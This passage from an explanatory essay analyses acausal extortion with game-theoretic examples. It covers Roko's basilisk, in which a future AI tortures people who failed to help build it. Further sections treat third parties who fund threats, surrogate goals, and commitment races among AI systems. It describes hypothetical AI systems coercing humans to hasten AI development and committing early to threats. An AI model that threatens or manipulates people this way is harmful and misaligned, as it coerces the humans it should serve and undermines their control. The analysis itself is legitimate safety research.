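A refusal policy has to be very effective to be worth its risk when Bob faces one threatener, but with a hundred it can be worth the risk even if it barely works, because giving in to one leaves ninety-nine others. The table also makes giving in look better than it is, because it assumes that the number of threateners stays the same when Bob is known to give in. A reputation for giving in would attract agents who otherwise had no reason to threaten him.

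Refusing helps Bob only against agents whose threats depend on whether they expect him to comply. If all ten would make and carry out their threats whatever his policy, he is 90 units better off serving one than refusing them all. But an AI that can't predict Bob has no good reason to threaten him acausally. For this case to apply, Bob would have to believe that the AIs can predict how he will respond to a threat, but can't predict that he will refuse.

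Giving in also invites counter-threats. In a discussion that Horosphere describes, a user called Interstice argued that so many possible AI systems would compete for influence over humans that nobody could make an informed choice to obey one, especially as the others would have an incentive to punish whoever did. A counter-threat can be smaller than the original threat and still cancel it. If the first AI threatens to make Bob 100 units worse off, and obeying would leave him 10 units worse off, a rival only has to threaten him with a loss of just over 90 units for obeying.

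This doesn't give Bob a reason to obey the rival, whose demand is also a threat. If he firmly refuses both, neither has anything to gain from him. But counter-threats make him a less valuable target, because a rival might threaten him with something worse. This can protect him only if the rivals can predict both Bob and one another, and care enough about his choice to use resources to punish him.

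Other agents might penalise the threatener instead of Bob. When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post in 2010, he suggested that a friendly AI would probably cancel out whatever anyone did in response to real acausal blackmail, so that blackmailers would have no motive to try it. Horosphere considers a harsher version, in which friendly AIs elsewhere in the universe attack AIs that torture their creators.

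Even a slight risk of this could outweigh what the AI gains from one person. Suppose the AI would control a billion stars if it existed, and each helper raises its chance of existing by one in a billion. One person's help is then worth one star to it on average. If being known as a torturer would lose it an average of a millionth of its stars, or 1,000 stars, it gains from the threat only if the threat persuades more than 1,000 people who wouldn't have helped otherwise.

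Horosphere thinks that a millionth is probably far too high. Hostile AI systems might greatly outnumber friendly ones and be able to defeat them, or the two might be too far apart ever to meet. If they never meet, the penalty has to be acausal too, and is as hard to enforce as Critch's norms. So Bob can reasonably hope for such a penalty, but he shouldn't depend on it.

### Whether the threateners could agree

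Conflicting demands would no longer protect Bob if the threateners agreed on a shared demand. Horosphere thinks agents that can compete acausally could probably also cooperate, and would gain more by doing so. They might all demand, for instance, that people hasten the arrival of powerful AI of any kind. In a later comment, Horosphere wondered whether AI systems would prefer their creators to build AI representative of what evolved intelligences generally produce, and would form a coalition to reward or spare creators who did.

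If all ten AI systems agreed to make the same demand, Bob could satisfy them all at a loss of 10 units instead of facing an expected loss of 1,000. Refusing would be better only if his policy deterred more than 99% of the threats, compared with 9% without the agreement. Complying could be better even if the agreement weren't unanimous. If six made the common demand and the other four punished anyone who met it, and his policy deterred nobody, he would expect to lose 410 by complying and 600 by refusing.

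But rivals can't easily agree on what to demand. At most one of the ten AIs will exist. If one of them is certain to exist, anything that makes one more likely makes the others less likely overall. They can all become more likely only if there is a chance that none of them will exist.

Suppose each of the ten possible AIs has an 8% chance of being built, which leaves a 20% chance of no AI at all. If haste reduced the chance of no AI to 10% and benefited them equally, each would gain one percentage point. But suppose one of them is a safe AI that takes careful work to build, and haste halves its chance from 8% to 4%. The other nine would then gain about 1.6 points each, and the safe AI would have good reason to oppose them.

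Agents who could all gain from an agreement would still have to settle on one of many possible agreements without communicating, which is the problem Treutlein describes. The people they threatened would then have to work out which one they had chosen. If half of Bob's contemporaries thought the threateners wanted AI sooner and half thought they wanted it built in some particular way, the threat would do little to advance any common aim.

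The threateners could instead agree to spare one another but not humans. Horosphere accepts that norms against extortion may exist among minds that can reason fluently about each other, but fears that humans don't reason well enough about other minds to be protected. People similarly leave animals out of their agreements because animals can't argue their case. Horosphere adds that an AI might hesitate to exploit weaker minds if it feared that more capable ones would do the same to it, but that it might also be sure no more capable mind existed.

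*Worrying less about acausal extortion* starts from a similar picture but reaches a more comforting conclusion. The post compares humanity among distant superintelligences to a child in a room full of adults, some of them friendly. Humans probably can't take part in acausal dealings yet, in which case nobody can acausally extort them either.

For Horosphere's version to work, humans must understand an AI well enough for its threats to influence them, but not well enough to be covered by its norms. That is possible, since a person can understand a demand without being able to bargain over it. But every reason to think humans are too limited to be covered by the norms is also a reason to doubt that they can tell a real threat from a bluff. And although an agreement that leaves humans unprotected permits an AI to threaten them, the AI would still need a reason to think it would benefit from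 doing so.

Horosphere points out that LessWrong's users reject the basilisk for different reasons, and takes this as a sign that the question remains open. But an argument with six premises can fail in several places at once, so critics who attack different premises may all be right. Horosphere also argues that, because the torture would be so terrible, the burden of proof is on those who say that the AI won't torture anyone. The same reasoning would put a burden of proof on anyone who denied that a rival AI would torture people for complying.

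Horosphere concludes that a rational person who had thought about the argument deeply enough would try to speed up AI development, and admits that this would also be bad. If Bob's efforts raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed eight billion people by one in a billion, they would cause eight deaths on average. Unless he gives those deaths no weight, he loses far more by complying than the 10 units in the examples.

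The case for complying is therefore very weak. It requires that an AI would punish past choices, that humans can predict it, and that its rivals would go along with it. Horosphere gives reasons why each of these might be true, but no good evidence that any of them is.

Much of this reassurance depends on human limitations. One reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that such threats probably don't work between AI systems and humans, but worried about what would happen once advanced AI exists, because AI systems may be able to predict one another well enough for the threats to work.

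## A third party who pays for a threat to be carried out

A refusal policy protects Bob because Alice loses $500 if she presses the button and gets no ransom. A third agent, Carol, has no button but promises Alice $600 each time Alice destroys Bob's money.

| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays $1,000, and Alice leaves him alone | $11,000 | $9,000 |
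| Alice presses and collects from Carol | $10,100 | $0 |

Alice now earns $100 by pressing, so she would press even if she knew Bob would never pay. An FDT agent in Bob's place has no reason to refuse, because refusing no longer makes her less likely to press.

Alice's demand is now an offer to forgo $100. By default, she now presses, just as the flood was the default when she owned a pump. Any payment from Bob between $100 and $10,000 leaves both of them better off than if she presses. If they split the gain equally, Bob would pay $5,050, so $1,000 is a good price for him.

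But Bob needs a guarantee that he didn't need before. Without Carol, Alice had no reason to press the button once he had paid, since pressing would only lose her $500. With Carol's promise still open, she can take his $1,000, press anyway and finish with $11,100. Bob should therefore pay only if Alice can commit herself to not pressing, or if he can buy the button. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) mentions another device in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Two people who distrust each other can let someone they both trust hold the stakes.

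### Why Carol pays

Carol may simply be investing in extortion. Suppose she takes half of any ransom. If Bob pays, she and Alice get $500 each. If he refuses, Alice gains $100 and Carol loses $600. The $600 goes from Carol to Alice, so it cancels out of their joint expected gain, which is 1000p − 500(1 − p), where p is the chance that Bob pays. This equals Alice's expected gain when she worked alone, and it is positive only if p is above a third.

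Carol needs a higher p to profit than she and Alice do as a pair. With half the ransom, she makes money only if p is above 6/11, or about 55%. Her threshold can't fall below a third under any split, because she has to give Alice at least $500 for pressing and can't take more than $1,000. If she knows that Bob will refuse, she makes no promise, so his refusal policy works as before.

Bob's firmness works only if Carol knows about it, though. If Alice can tell that Bob is firm but Carol can't, Alice will ruin him and collect her $600. Bob has to deter whoever bears the loss, who may be someone he has never heard of.

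Now suppose Carol hates Bob, and his ruin is worth $700 to her. She gains $100 each time she pays Alice, whether or not Bob would have paid a ransom. No policy of refusing can deter her, because she wants what happens when Bob refuses. If Bob gives in, she sees him lose $1,000 and spends nothing.

Carol may also have both motives. If Bob's ruin is worth V dollars to her, then pressing costs the pair 500 − V, and they profit from threatening him if p is above (500 − V)/(1500 − V).

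| Worth of Bob's ruin to Carol | Chance of payment above which the pair profits |
|---|---|
| $0 | 33% |
| $250 | 20% |
| $400 | 9% |
| $500 or more | any chance at all |

If Carol is only mildly hostile, she therefore endangers people whose refusal is in doubt, but not Bob if he is certain to refuse and this is known. Once his ruin is worth more than $500 to her, refusing doesn't protect him.

### Telling a hostile paymaster from an investor

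Bob has to apply Elhauge's test for contrived threats to Carol rather than Alice, because Alice would carry out the threat for Carol's money anyway. If Carol is an investor, she wouldn't have promised Alice anything without a ransom to share, but if she is Bob's enemy, she would have.

Bob may have little evidence of Carol's motive. Whatever it is, Alice wants him to know about Carol, because he will then be frightened into paying $1,000, whereas Alice gets only $100 if he doesn't know. This also gives Alice a reason to make Carol up. If Carol is hostile, she might prefer secrecy, since Bob can't buy his way out of a danger he doesn't know about. She might also raise her payment to Alice above $1,500, so that Alice would rather press than take the ransom. If Carol does neither, she may be an investor, but she may also be an enemy who doesn't think Bob's ruin is worth $1,500.

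Alice could get the same result without Carol by changing her own goals so that she values Bob's ruin as much as $600. She would then want to press for its own sake, and her demand would again look like an offer to give up something she wants. If agents refuse threats and accept offers, other agents have a motive to become spiteful.

The change is still a gamble. By the goals Alice has when she decides to change, she gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he doesn't. She faced the same stakes when she considered binding herself to press, so the threshold is again a one-in-three chance that Bob pays. The satisfaction she will later get from Bob's ruin cancels out, as an investor's $600 does, because she doesn't value it yet. So if she foresees that Bob will refuse even after she has changed, she has no reason to change.

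Bob's policy should then depend on how Alice came to have her goals. Kosoy said that a sane driver swerves for a rock. But if people turn themselves into rocks because drivers swerve, a driver who never swerves for such people gives them no reason to do it, though he may not be able to tell them from ordinary rocks.

Suppose Bob can't tell why someone would enjoy ruining him, so he has to treat all such people alike. Let n be the chance that he meets someone who is spiteful by nature and will accept $1,000 to leave him alone, and let m be the chance that he meets someone who became spiteful only because she predicted that he would pay. If he always pays, he loses $1,000(n + m) on average. If he always refuses, the second kind never appears, and he loses $10,000n on average. Refusing is better only if m is more than nine times n, which means his willingness to pay would have to create more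 than nine spiteful people for every one who is spiteful by nature.

Both figures are hard to estimate. The calculation also favours refusal because it assumes that everyone who might change predicts Bob correctly. Anyone who wrongly expected him to pay would already have changed, and would ruin him.

### Handing the threat to someone else

Carol, a third party, pays Alice to carry out a threat. A threatener can also make her threat more credible by giving money to a third party, but this doesn't make the threat profitable to carry out.

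Schelling suggests that a threatener can bind herself by handing the threat to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out and who isn't responsible for the further costs. He gives the example of extorters who employ thugs and sadists, because the victim can believe that such people will do what their employer might be unwilling to do.

He illustrates this with a small game. The first mover picks Left or Right, then the second mover picks Up or Down. Each entry below gives the payoffs of the first mover, the second mover, and an agent to whom the second mover could delegate her choice.

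| | First mover picks Left | First mover picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 5, 2 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Down | 4, 0, 1 | 5, 1, 0 |

If the second mover keeps her choice, she answers Left with Up and Right with Down. The first mover therefore picks Right and gets 5, while she gets 1. She would like to threaten to answer Right with Up, but the first mover wouldn't believe her, because carrying out the threat would leave her with nothing. The agent prefers Up in either case. Once she has irrevocably given the agent the choice, the first mover does best to pick Left, and she gets 5. Even if she has to pay the agent's 2 herself, she keeps 3.

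Alice could similarly give her button to a henchman and promise him $100 if he presses it when Bob refuses. If she still covers the $500, a refusal now costs her $600, and the threat is worth making only if p is above 37.5%. If she instead gives the button to a sadist who would press it for free, the threshold returns to a third. Alice doesn't profit from a refusal in either case, so Bob's policy deters her as long as she learns of it before she gives the button away.

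### What the other side has to know about the contract

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which players hire agents to play for them, under contracts that everyone knows. It shows that every efficient, or Pareto optimal, outcome can become the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player relies on a threat that she would not want to carry out when the time came.

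The result doesn't favour threateners or their targets. If nobody presses the button, Alice and Bob have $20,000 between them whether or not Bob has paid, so both outcomes are Pareto optimal. Bob can also hire an agent, for example one who loses his job if he ever pays a ransom. Whether the contracts lead to peace or payment depends on who signs which one and what each side can see when signing.

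Secret contracts achieve less. Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that they can't serve as precommitments if two conditions hold and everyone knows it: some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do his job, and the agent and his employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz finds exceptions when these conditions fail. The general result holds because Bob can't react to a contract he can't see. If he is going to refuse, Alice does best to sign one that spares him, and he can work that out.

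However, Katz's result concerns Nash equilibrium outcomes, and Bob's paying is already one of those without any contract. If Bob expects Alice to press when he refuses, he pays, and she loses nothing by planning to press because she never has to do it. This equilibrium is weak because Alice wouldn't press if Bob did refuse. A secret contract with a henchman can remove that weakness. As long as Bob pays, Alice never has to honour the expensive clause and gains nothing by removing it. But there is also an equilibrium in which Alice signs no such contract and Bob refuses. Trockel's chain store had the same two possibilities, and here too the result depends on what everyone expects.

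In an acausal threat, Bob never sees any contract, so a secret contract can influence him in the same way as a public one if he can predict what Alice would sign.

### Where to leave a deposit

Alice could also commit herself by promising to pay a penalty if she backs down. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analyse games in which the players first make binding offers to pay one another, depending on what everyone does, and then play. They show that the players don't always reach an efficient outcome, even though contracts cost nothing and everyone knows the payoffs.

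They find that with two players, an equilibrium of the original game survives when players can make offers if and only if it gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself if she alone could make offers. With three or more players, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises survives, including bad ones.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why, with the same payoffs as before. Suppose only the first player can make offers. She promises to pay the second player 1.01 if he cooperates while she defects, and a ruinous sum if she cooperates. He then gets 1.01 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. She gets 6 for defecting alone and keeps 4.99 after paying him. Since each player could get nearly 5 this way, joint defection is no longer an equilibrium.

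The players might try to protect joint defection by each promising to forfeit 10 for cooperating. If there are only two players, each must pay the forfeit to the other. The first player could then offer the second 11.01 to cooperate, get 10 back as the second player's forfeit, and be no worse off than before. If a third player receives the forfeits instead, the first player gets nothing back. She would have to spend more than 11 to gain 5, so both players go on defecting. Other promises can support joint cooperation, so adding a third player makes more outcomes stable but doesn't ensure a good one.

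Alice's threat benefits from a third party in the same way. Suppose she promises to forfeit $2,000 if Bob refuses and she doesn't press. If the money goes to Bob, he can promise in advance to return it, so her commitment doesn't make the threat more credible. If it goes to Carol, Bob would have to give Alice more than $1,500 to make backing down as attractive as pressing, so it would be cheaper for him to pay the $1,000 ransom.

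### When the parties can tear up the contract

These offers are binding, but people often renegotiate. Schelling points out that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would benefit from undoing the commitment behind it. They may still be unable to do so because they disagree about how, or because the threatener has staked her reputation on the threat.

Alice may not need Bob's help to get out of the contract. If Carol holds the $2,000 deposit, she gets nothing when Alice presses the button. After Bob refuses, Carol would accept $100 to cancel the arrangement, and Alice would rather lose $100 than $500. The henchman would also return the button for anything over $100, and Alice would save money by paying him up to $600. If Bob expects such a deal, he refuses, and the contract hasn't committed Alice to anything.

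The effect of renegotiation depends on when it happens. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* considers two competing firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts only until the contracts become common knowledge, which happens before the managers play. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the set of equilibria becomes much larger and includes one in which the firms maximise their joint profit. Alice's problem, by contrast, comes from revisions made after Bob has refused.

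Commitments that depend on an indifferent third party tend to fail when they are tested, but a contract with a hostile Carol doesn't have this weakness. If Bob's ruin is worth $700 to her, she and Alice together gain $200 when Alice presses, so they have no reason to cancel unless someone else pays them to.

### Paying only some of the time

Someone who always refuses to pay loses everything if he is threatened by mistake. Bob could instead pay with a probability just low enough to make threats unprofitable. Yudkowsky proposed a rule of this kind for dividing money. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10, and a second person can accept or leave both with nothing. The second thinks $5 each would be fair. If the first offers $4 and keeps $6, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the first averages slightly less than the $5 he would have got by making the fair offer.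 If the first offers $1, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

If Alice acts alone, Bob can pay with a probability just below a third. She then expects a small loss from threatening him, so this policy deters her just as always refusing would. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing. Bob can lose much less when threats are expensive to carry out. If pressing cost Alice $5,000, he could pay with a probability just below five sixths, and would lose only about $2,500 on average if she still threatened him.

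The rule also works when an investor backs Alice, because the two of them together still lose $500 when Alice presses. Bob must pay less often if Carol funds Alice because she wants him ruined. If his ruin is worth $400 to Carol, he can pay at most 9% of the time and still deter the pair. If it is worth more than $500 to her, no probability of paying deters them, and they will ruin Bob even if he never pays.

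Bob also has to know what pressing costs Alice. Suppose he pays 33% of the time, without knowing that Carol covers $400 of Alice's $500 cost. Alice then expects to gain $330 from the times he pays and lose $67 from the times he doesn't, so his rule rewards her for threatening him. If he has no idea what pressing costs her, the only way he can be sure not to reward a threat is never to pay, which brings back the risk he wanted to avoid.

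Bob can still use the rule for haggling. If he accepts that Alice will press by default, and thinks $5,050 is the fair price of stopping her, he can respond to a demand for $9,000 by paying it with a probability slightly below 56%. Alice then averages just under $5,050. This limits what she can extract but treats her as a legitimate trading partner, which Bob would regret if Carol turned out to be an investor.

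### Giving the threatener something harmless to destroy

Surrogate goals are meant to make a failed threat harmless, not to reduce the number of threats. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at CLR, and Baumann named it a year later.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of an agent who comes to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Suppose Bob does this, and would give up as much to prevent the sphere as to save his $10,000. If making one costs Alice $500, she can threaten to make it instead of pressing the button. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, he keeps his money and the sphere exists, which he would not have minded before he changed his goals. Baumann stresses that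 Bob may still lose money to extortion, since he should respond to the new threats as he did to the old ones.

The new goal shouldn't interfere with the rest of Bob's life, which is why Baumann chose an object that hardly ever occurs. Alice shouldn't be able to violate both goals with one act. She also has to believe that Bob has really changed. But once he has, he has a reason to hide it, because people who know could threaten to make spheres. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change beforehand.

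Finally, sphere threats should be exactly as attractive as the original ones. Bob will get more threats if they are more attractive, and Alice may keep threatening his money if they are less so. Threateners might also punish people for adopting goals that make extortion harder, by targeting what those people cared about before.

Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, objected that an agent who now cares about spheres has reason to protect them with another surrogate. Baumann answered that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of treating sphere threats as serious.

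Surrogate goals can protect Bob from an investor, who doesn't care what Alice threatens as long as Bob pays. They don't protect him from a hostile Carol, who pays for Bob's ruin and not for platinum. If Bob pays with probability p, Alice expects 1000p + 100(1 − p) from threatening his money and 1000p − 500(1 − p) from threatening the sphere. Threatening his money is better by 600(1 − p), so she prefers it unless Bob is certain to pay, in which case the two are equal. She could even demand a ransom for the sphere and then press the button to collect Carol's fee.

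A small subsidy can also spoil the scheme if Bob doesn't know who receives it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists as a main obstacle private information about how attractive the two kinds of threat are. Baumann's quantitative model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) focuses on what the threatener privately knows about her costs, including how third parties would react.

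Suppose half of Bob's possible threateners would lose $200 of business by destroying his money, while the other half would secretly receive $200 for it. Pressing then costs the first group $700 and the second group $300. A sphere that costs $500 diverts the first group but not the second. A sphere that diverts both has to cost less than $300, but this attracts more threats, because the first group then needs only a 23% chance of payment to make a threat worthwhile, compared with 41% without a sphere.

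A surrogate goal may fail to deflect threats when other potential targets share the original goal. In Baumann's example, the original goal is survival, which an agent's relatives care about too. If each relative adopts a different surrogate, a threat to kill still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate affects only one person, so the threatener may prefer to threaten the original goal. Baumann suggests that surrogate goals should overlap between people as much as the original goals do, but doesn't know how agents who can't communicate would arrange this. Some agents might also cheat by picking a rarer surrogate that fewer people would threaten.

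### Making the payment pointless

Bob can do more against a hostile Carol by making it impossible for Alice to prove that she destroyed his money. Carol then can't make the fee depend on whether Alice did it. She would have to pay on trust, and Alice would do better to claim the $600 without pressing the button. A compulsory secret ballot works similarly. Schelling explains that it protects voters from intimidation because they can't prove how they voted, so nobody can know whether to punish them.

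Schelling also suggests that people who arrange in advance to share a risk with others may become visibly insensitive to threats. If Bob insures the full $10,000, he loses nothing by refusing, so an investor can expect no ransom from him. If Carol wants Bob to be poor, she gets nothing for her money either. But if she only wants the money destroyed, or also hates the insurer, Alice will still make the threat, and the insurer will be in the position Bob was in before he bought insurance.

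Retaliation can make a refusal policy work again if it raises Alice's cost of carrying out the threat above what anyone will pay her to do it. If Bob is certain to use the retaliatory button from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500, and Carol has to offer more than that to persuade her. Carol won't do so if Bob's ruin is worth only $700 to her. Retaliation that took just over $200 from Alice would be enough to deter her, because her costs would then exceed $700.

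Carol may have her own reasons not to pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that an agent who reasons acausally may take its own decision to extort someone as a sign that others will extort it. The same reasoning applies to paying for threats. If Carol gains $100 by having Bob ruined and has $10,000 to lose, she should not pay if doing so would raise, by more than one percentage point, her estimate of the chance that someone like her will pay to have her ruined. This won't deter Carol if she has nothing to lose, or if she is sure that nobody else reasons as she does.

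## Several agents racing to commit first

In most of the cases so far, only one side's commitment was in place when the other side chose. Alice's commitment to press the button and Bob's refusal policy each worked if the other agent had to take it as given. When both can commit, the outcome depends on which one has to adapt to the other. With a third agent, two commitments may also be impossible to satisfy at once.

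### Writing down nine

Vladimir Slepnev described a game in 2011 that shows how a player can gain by committing. According to the account quoted in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise they both get nothing. One player is human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. She reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she writes, so she can safely write 9. It does, and writes 1, because $1 is better than nothing.

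The human can't simulate UDT, but she wins because she knows that it will predict her and make its best response. One reader of the post compared this to showing your number and leaving the room before the other player has written anything, though the logical order of the moves matters here, not when each player writes. One agent moves logically before another if the second's choice depends on the first's but not the other way round, so a good predictor easily ends up moving second.

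The prediction needn't be perfect. In a smaller version, the limit is 3 and each player in effect chooses between 1 and 2. Writing 1 always earns $1, while writing 2 earns $2 if the predictor foresees it and writes 1, and nothing otherwise. Writing 2 is therefore the better choice against any predictor who is right more than half the time.

UDT could instead follow a policy of writing 5 regardless of what it predicts the human will write. A human who knew about this policy would write 5 too. But the human in the story has only heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, and if she writes 9 anyway, both get nothing. Like Bob's refusal policy, this policy helps only if the other side's choice depends on it.

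### Adding a third player

Now suppose three players write numbers, with the same limit of 10 on the total. If two of them have each committed to 9, the total is at least 18, so all three get nothing whatever the third writes.

An equal split in whole numbers gives each player 3. Let r be the chance that at least one other player has also committed to 9. If the others lower their demands to fit a lone committer's, committing earns 9(1 − r) on average, which is more than 3 only if r is below 2/3.

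A demand for 9 is risky even when nobody else has committed, because it leaves the other two players only 1 to share. Neither loses anything by writing 1 instead of 0, and if both write 1, the total is 11. Demanding 8 avoids this problem, because both of the others can write 1. The threshold for r is then 5/8.

These thresholds assume that a player who doesn't commit always gets 3, but she gets only 1 if someone else has committed to 8. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − r) + r, and committing is better as long as r is below 5/6. A player who fears that others will commit therefore has less to lose by joining them.

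The table shows the equilibrium in which all the players commit with the same probability, if they decide independently and those who hold back can see the commitments and adapt to them.

| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 each | 3 each |
| Committer's demand | 9 | 8 |
| Chance that each player commits | 80% | 71% |
| Chance that at least two commit | 64% | 80% |
| Average payoff per player | 1.80 | 0.65 |

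With three players instead of two, each is less likely to commit, but incompatible commitments are more common. Each player ends up with about a fifth of what she would get from an equal split, compared with just over a third in the two-player game. There are better equilibria in which one player commits and the others give way, but everyone has to know which player will commit.

If the three agents reason alike and know it, each can see that they will all commit or all hold back, so they all hold back. Otherwise, there may be no clear logical order in which they move. If A adapts to what it predicts B will do, B to what it predicts C will do, and C to what it predicts A will do, none of them moves first.

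### Why agents commit before they have thought enough

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem as a commitment race. It arises among what he calls consequentialists, agents that look only at the expected results of their actions and ignore how the present situation came about. Such an agent threatens anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it has a reputation to protect. An agent that commits early can therefore largely control the behaviour of consequentialists that learn of its commitment before making their own.

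An agent would like to learn about the other agents and about bargaining before it commits. But if it learns that another agent has already committed, it will adapt to that commitment. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit a little sooner, while it still knows little, even though the group would gain if they all waited.

An agent can commit by becoming updateless, which Kokotajlo compares to making many commitments at once. A real agent can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs before doing this, so it has to decide how long to think first.

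Acausal bargaining adds to the pressure to commit early because many other agents may be predicting an agent's thoughts and acting on their predictions. The agent can't bluff, and any of the others might commit while it is still thinking. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of making an incompatible commitment in that time, an agent with one rival can reasonably wait. With 20 rivals, the chance that at least one makes such a commitment is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%.

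Even agents that only want to defend themselves can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and the second agent can't use more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 6.67 and the second 3.33. If each has committed to the rule that favours it, their demands total 11.67 units, and each regards the other as a bully.

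One of the three objections Kokotajlo considers is that no intelligent agent would make a commitment that we can already see is foolish. He answers that the race pushes agents to commit before they are as wise as we are, at least in the relevant ways.

Others point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, and could prove this more easily than a person could. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against, or have little reason to care about their reputation. People also sometimes fight ruinous conflicts, especially where there is no government to stop them.

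The last objection is that an agent that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other bad arguments for haste that it would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true, but doesn't think we should count on it. When he first described the problem, he wasn't certain it was serious, but by September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about. He had once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad he hadn't been able to bind himself to it.

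### Refusing to reward the first to commit

Yudkowsky answered that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears to have committed. His rule for dividing $10 was to accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other agent gains nothing by making it. Someone who demands $6 therefore does no better by committing to it early. He had invented TDT because he doubted that two highly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He equally doubted that one such agent could take $9 out of $10 just by moving first, especially if it was the less capable of the two.

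His rule is harder to apply when two agents have to respond to the same demand. In the three-player game, someone who demands 8 gets it only if both of the others accept. To keep her average at 3 or below, the probability that both accept must be at most 3/8. If each independently accepts with probability 3/8, they both accept only 14% of the time, and everyone gets nothing otherwise. They could each accept 61% of the time and still keep her average below 3, but each needs to know that the other is doing this. If each accepts and relies on the other to refuse, she gets her 8. The rule also can't help a player who finds that the other two have both committed to 8.

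On the other hand, additional agents with a veto make exploitation less attractive. Suppose an agent considers demanding 90% of something that it could otherwise share equally, and a single refusal leaves everyone with nothing. Against one other agent, the demand is worth making if the other is more than 56% likely to yield. With two others, each has to be at least 61% likely to yield, and with nine others, 78%. Kokotajlo similarly says that agents who expect many others to have defences against exploitation have good reason not to try it, because they would waste resources and the others might join forces against them.

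Kokotajlo accepts much of Yudkowsky's picture. He expects truly rational agents to handle these situations well, but is less confident that the AI systems people actually build will do so. Yudkowsky's agents aren't consequentialists in Kokotajlo's sense, because they take into account why someone is making a demand. Dai doubts that the kind of solution Yudkowsky describes exists, even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thought that agents might have to make the best commitments they could as fast as they could. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem.

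### Why being updateless doesn't settle the order

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), argues that Yudkowsky's reply is circular. If Bob knows that you follow the fair policy, he has no reason to commit to an unfair demand. But he may have committed earlier, when he expected you to follow some other policy. He can hope that you will check his commitments before making your own, just as you might hope that he will check yours, and he may avoid learning your policy for fear of weakening his own position.

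DiGiovanni also doubts that logical decision theories would make agents choose compatible policies. Bob may not follow such a theory. Even if he does, the theory is unlikely to determine everything about how he bargains, so your choice of a fair demand is weak evidence about what he will demand. And if Bob can make his choice independent of yours, he has a reason to do so whenever he expects you to concede.

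Martín Soto, another researcher on this problem, points out that an updateless agent's policy depends on its prior, the beliefs it held before it saw any evidence. The agent will follow that policy even if the prior poorly predicts what the other agents do. In the three-player game, demanding 8 is better than a sure 3 if the chance that both of the others will yield is above 37.5%. If three updateless agents each start out thinking that this chance is 40%, and see no correlation between their choices, each agent's updateless policy is to demand 8, so all three get nothing.

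Soto grants that a prior can allow for the possibility that it leaves out much of what matters, and that this helps. But a prior can only cover so much, and he thinks it falls well short of what an agent would need to know to commit permanently, especially in a world with many other agents. One reader replied that an updateless agent should still do at least as well as one that learns from evidence, since it can adopt a policy of learning wherever that looks best in advance. The reader also suggested that agents could use a common rule for resolving their conflicts to choose a joint policy. This would work if they agreed on the rule, but Kokotajlo's two AI systems are in conflict because they don't.

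Kokotajlo has suggested giving an agent a strict rule against letting anyone exploit it. DiGiovanni objected that this works reliably only if possible exploiters adapt to the rule, and that those who had committed first would not. Kokotajlo answered that those who had committed first may hurt the agent with the rule but can't exploit it, since they gain nothing by hurting it. That is correct, but an agent can still lose everything this way, as Bob did when Alice misjudged him.

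### Commitments that can be withdrawn

Several people have proposed procedures to reduce the damage. One, called Boomerang, gives agents a last chance to withdraw. It requires some shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, which must establish when each agent published its commitment. It works as follows:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, such as a minute.
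2. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. It submits this in a scrambled form that others can't read until later. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so agents have no reason to race to reveal it.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own delay ends later.

Suppose A, B and C commit to writing 8, in that order and one second apart. B can decide to withdraw if A keeps its commitment, and C can decide to withdraw if either A or B keeps its own. A keeps its commitment and the other two write 1. The procedure ensures that everyone gets some money, but A gets most of it for being a second faster. The procedure's designer accepts this because the aim is to have only one race, at the start.

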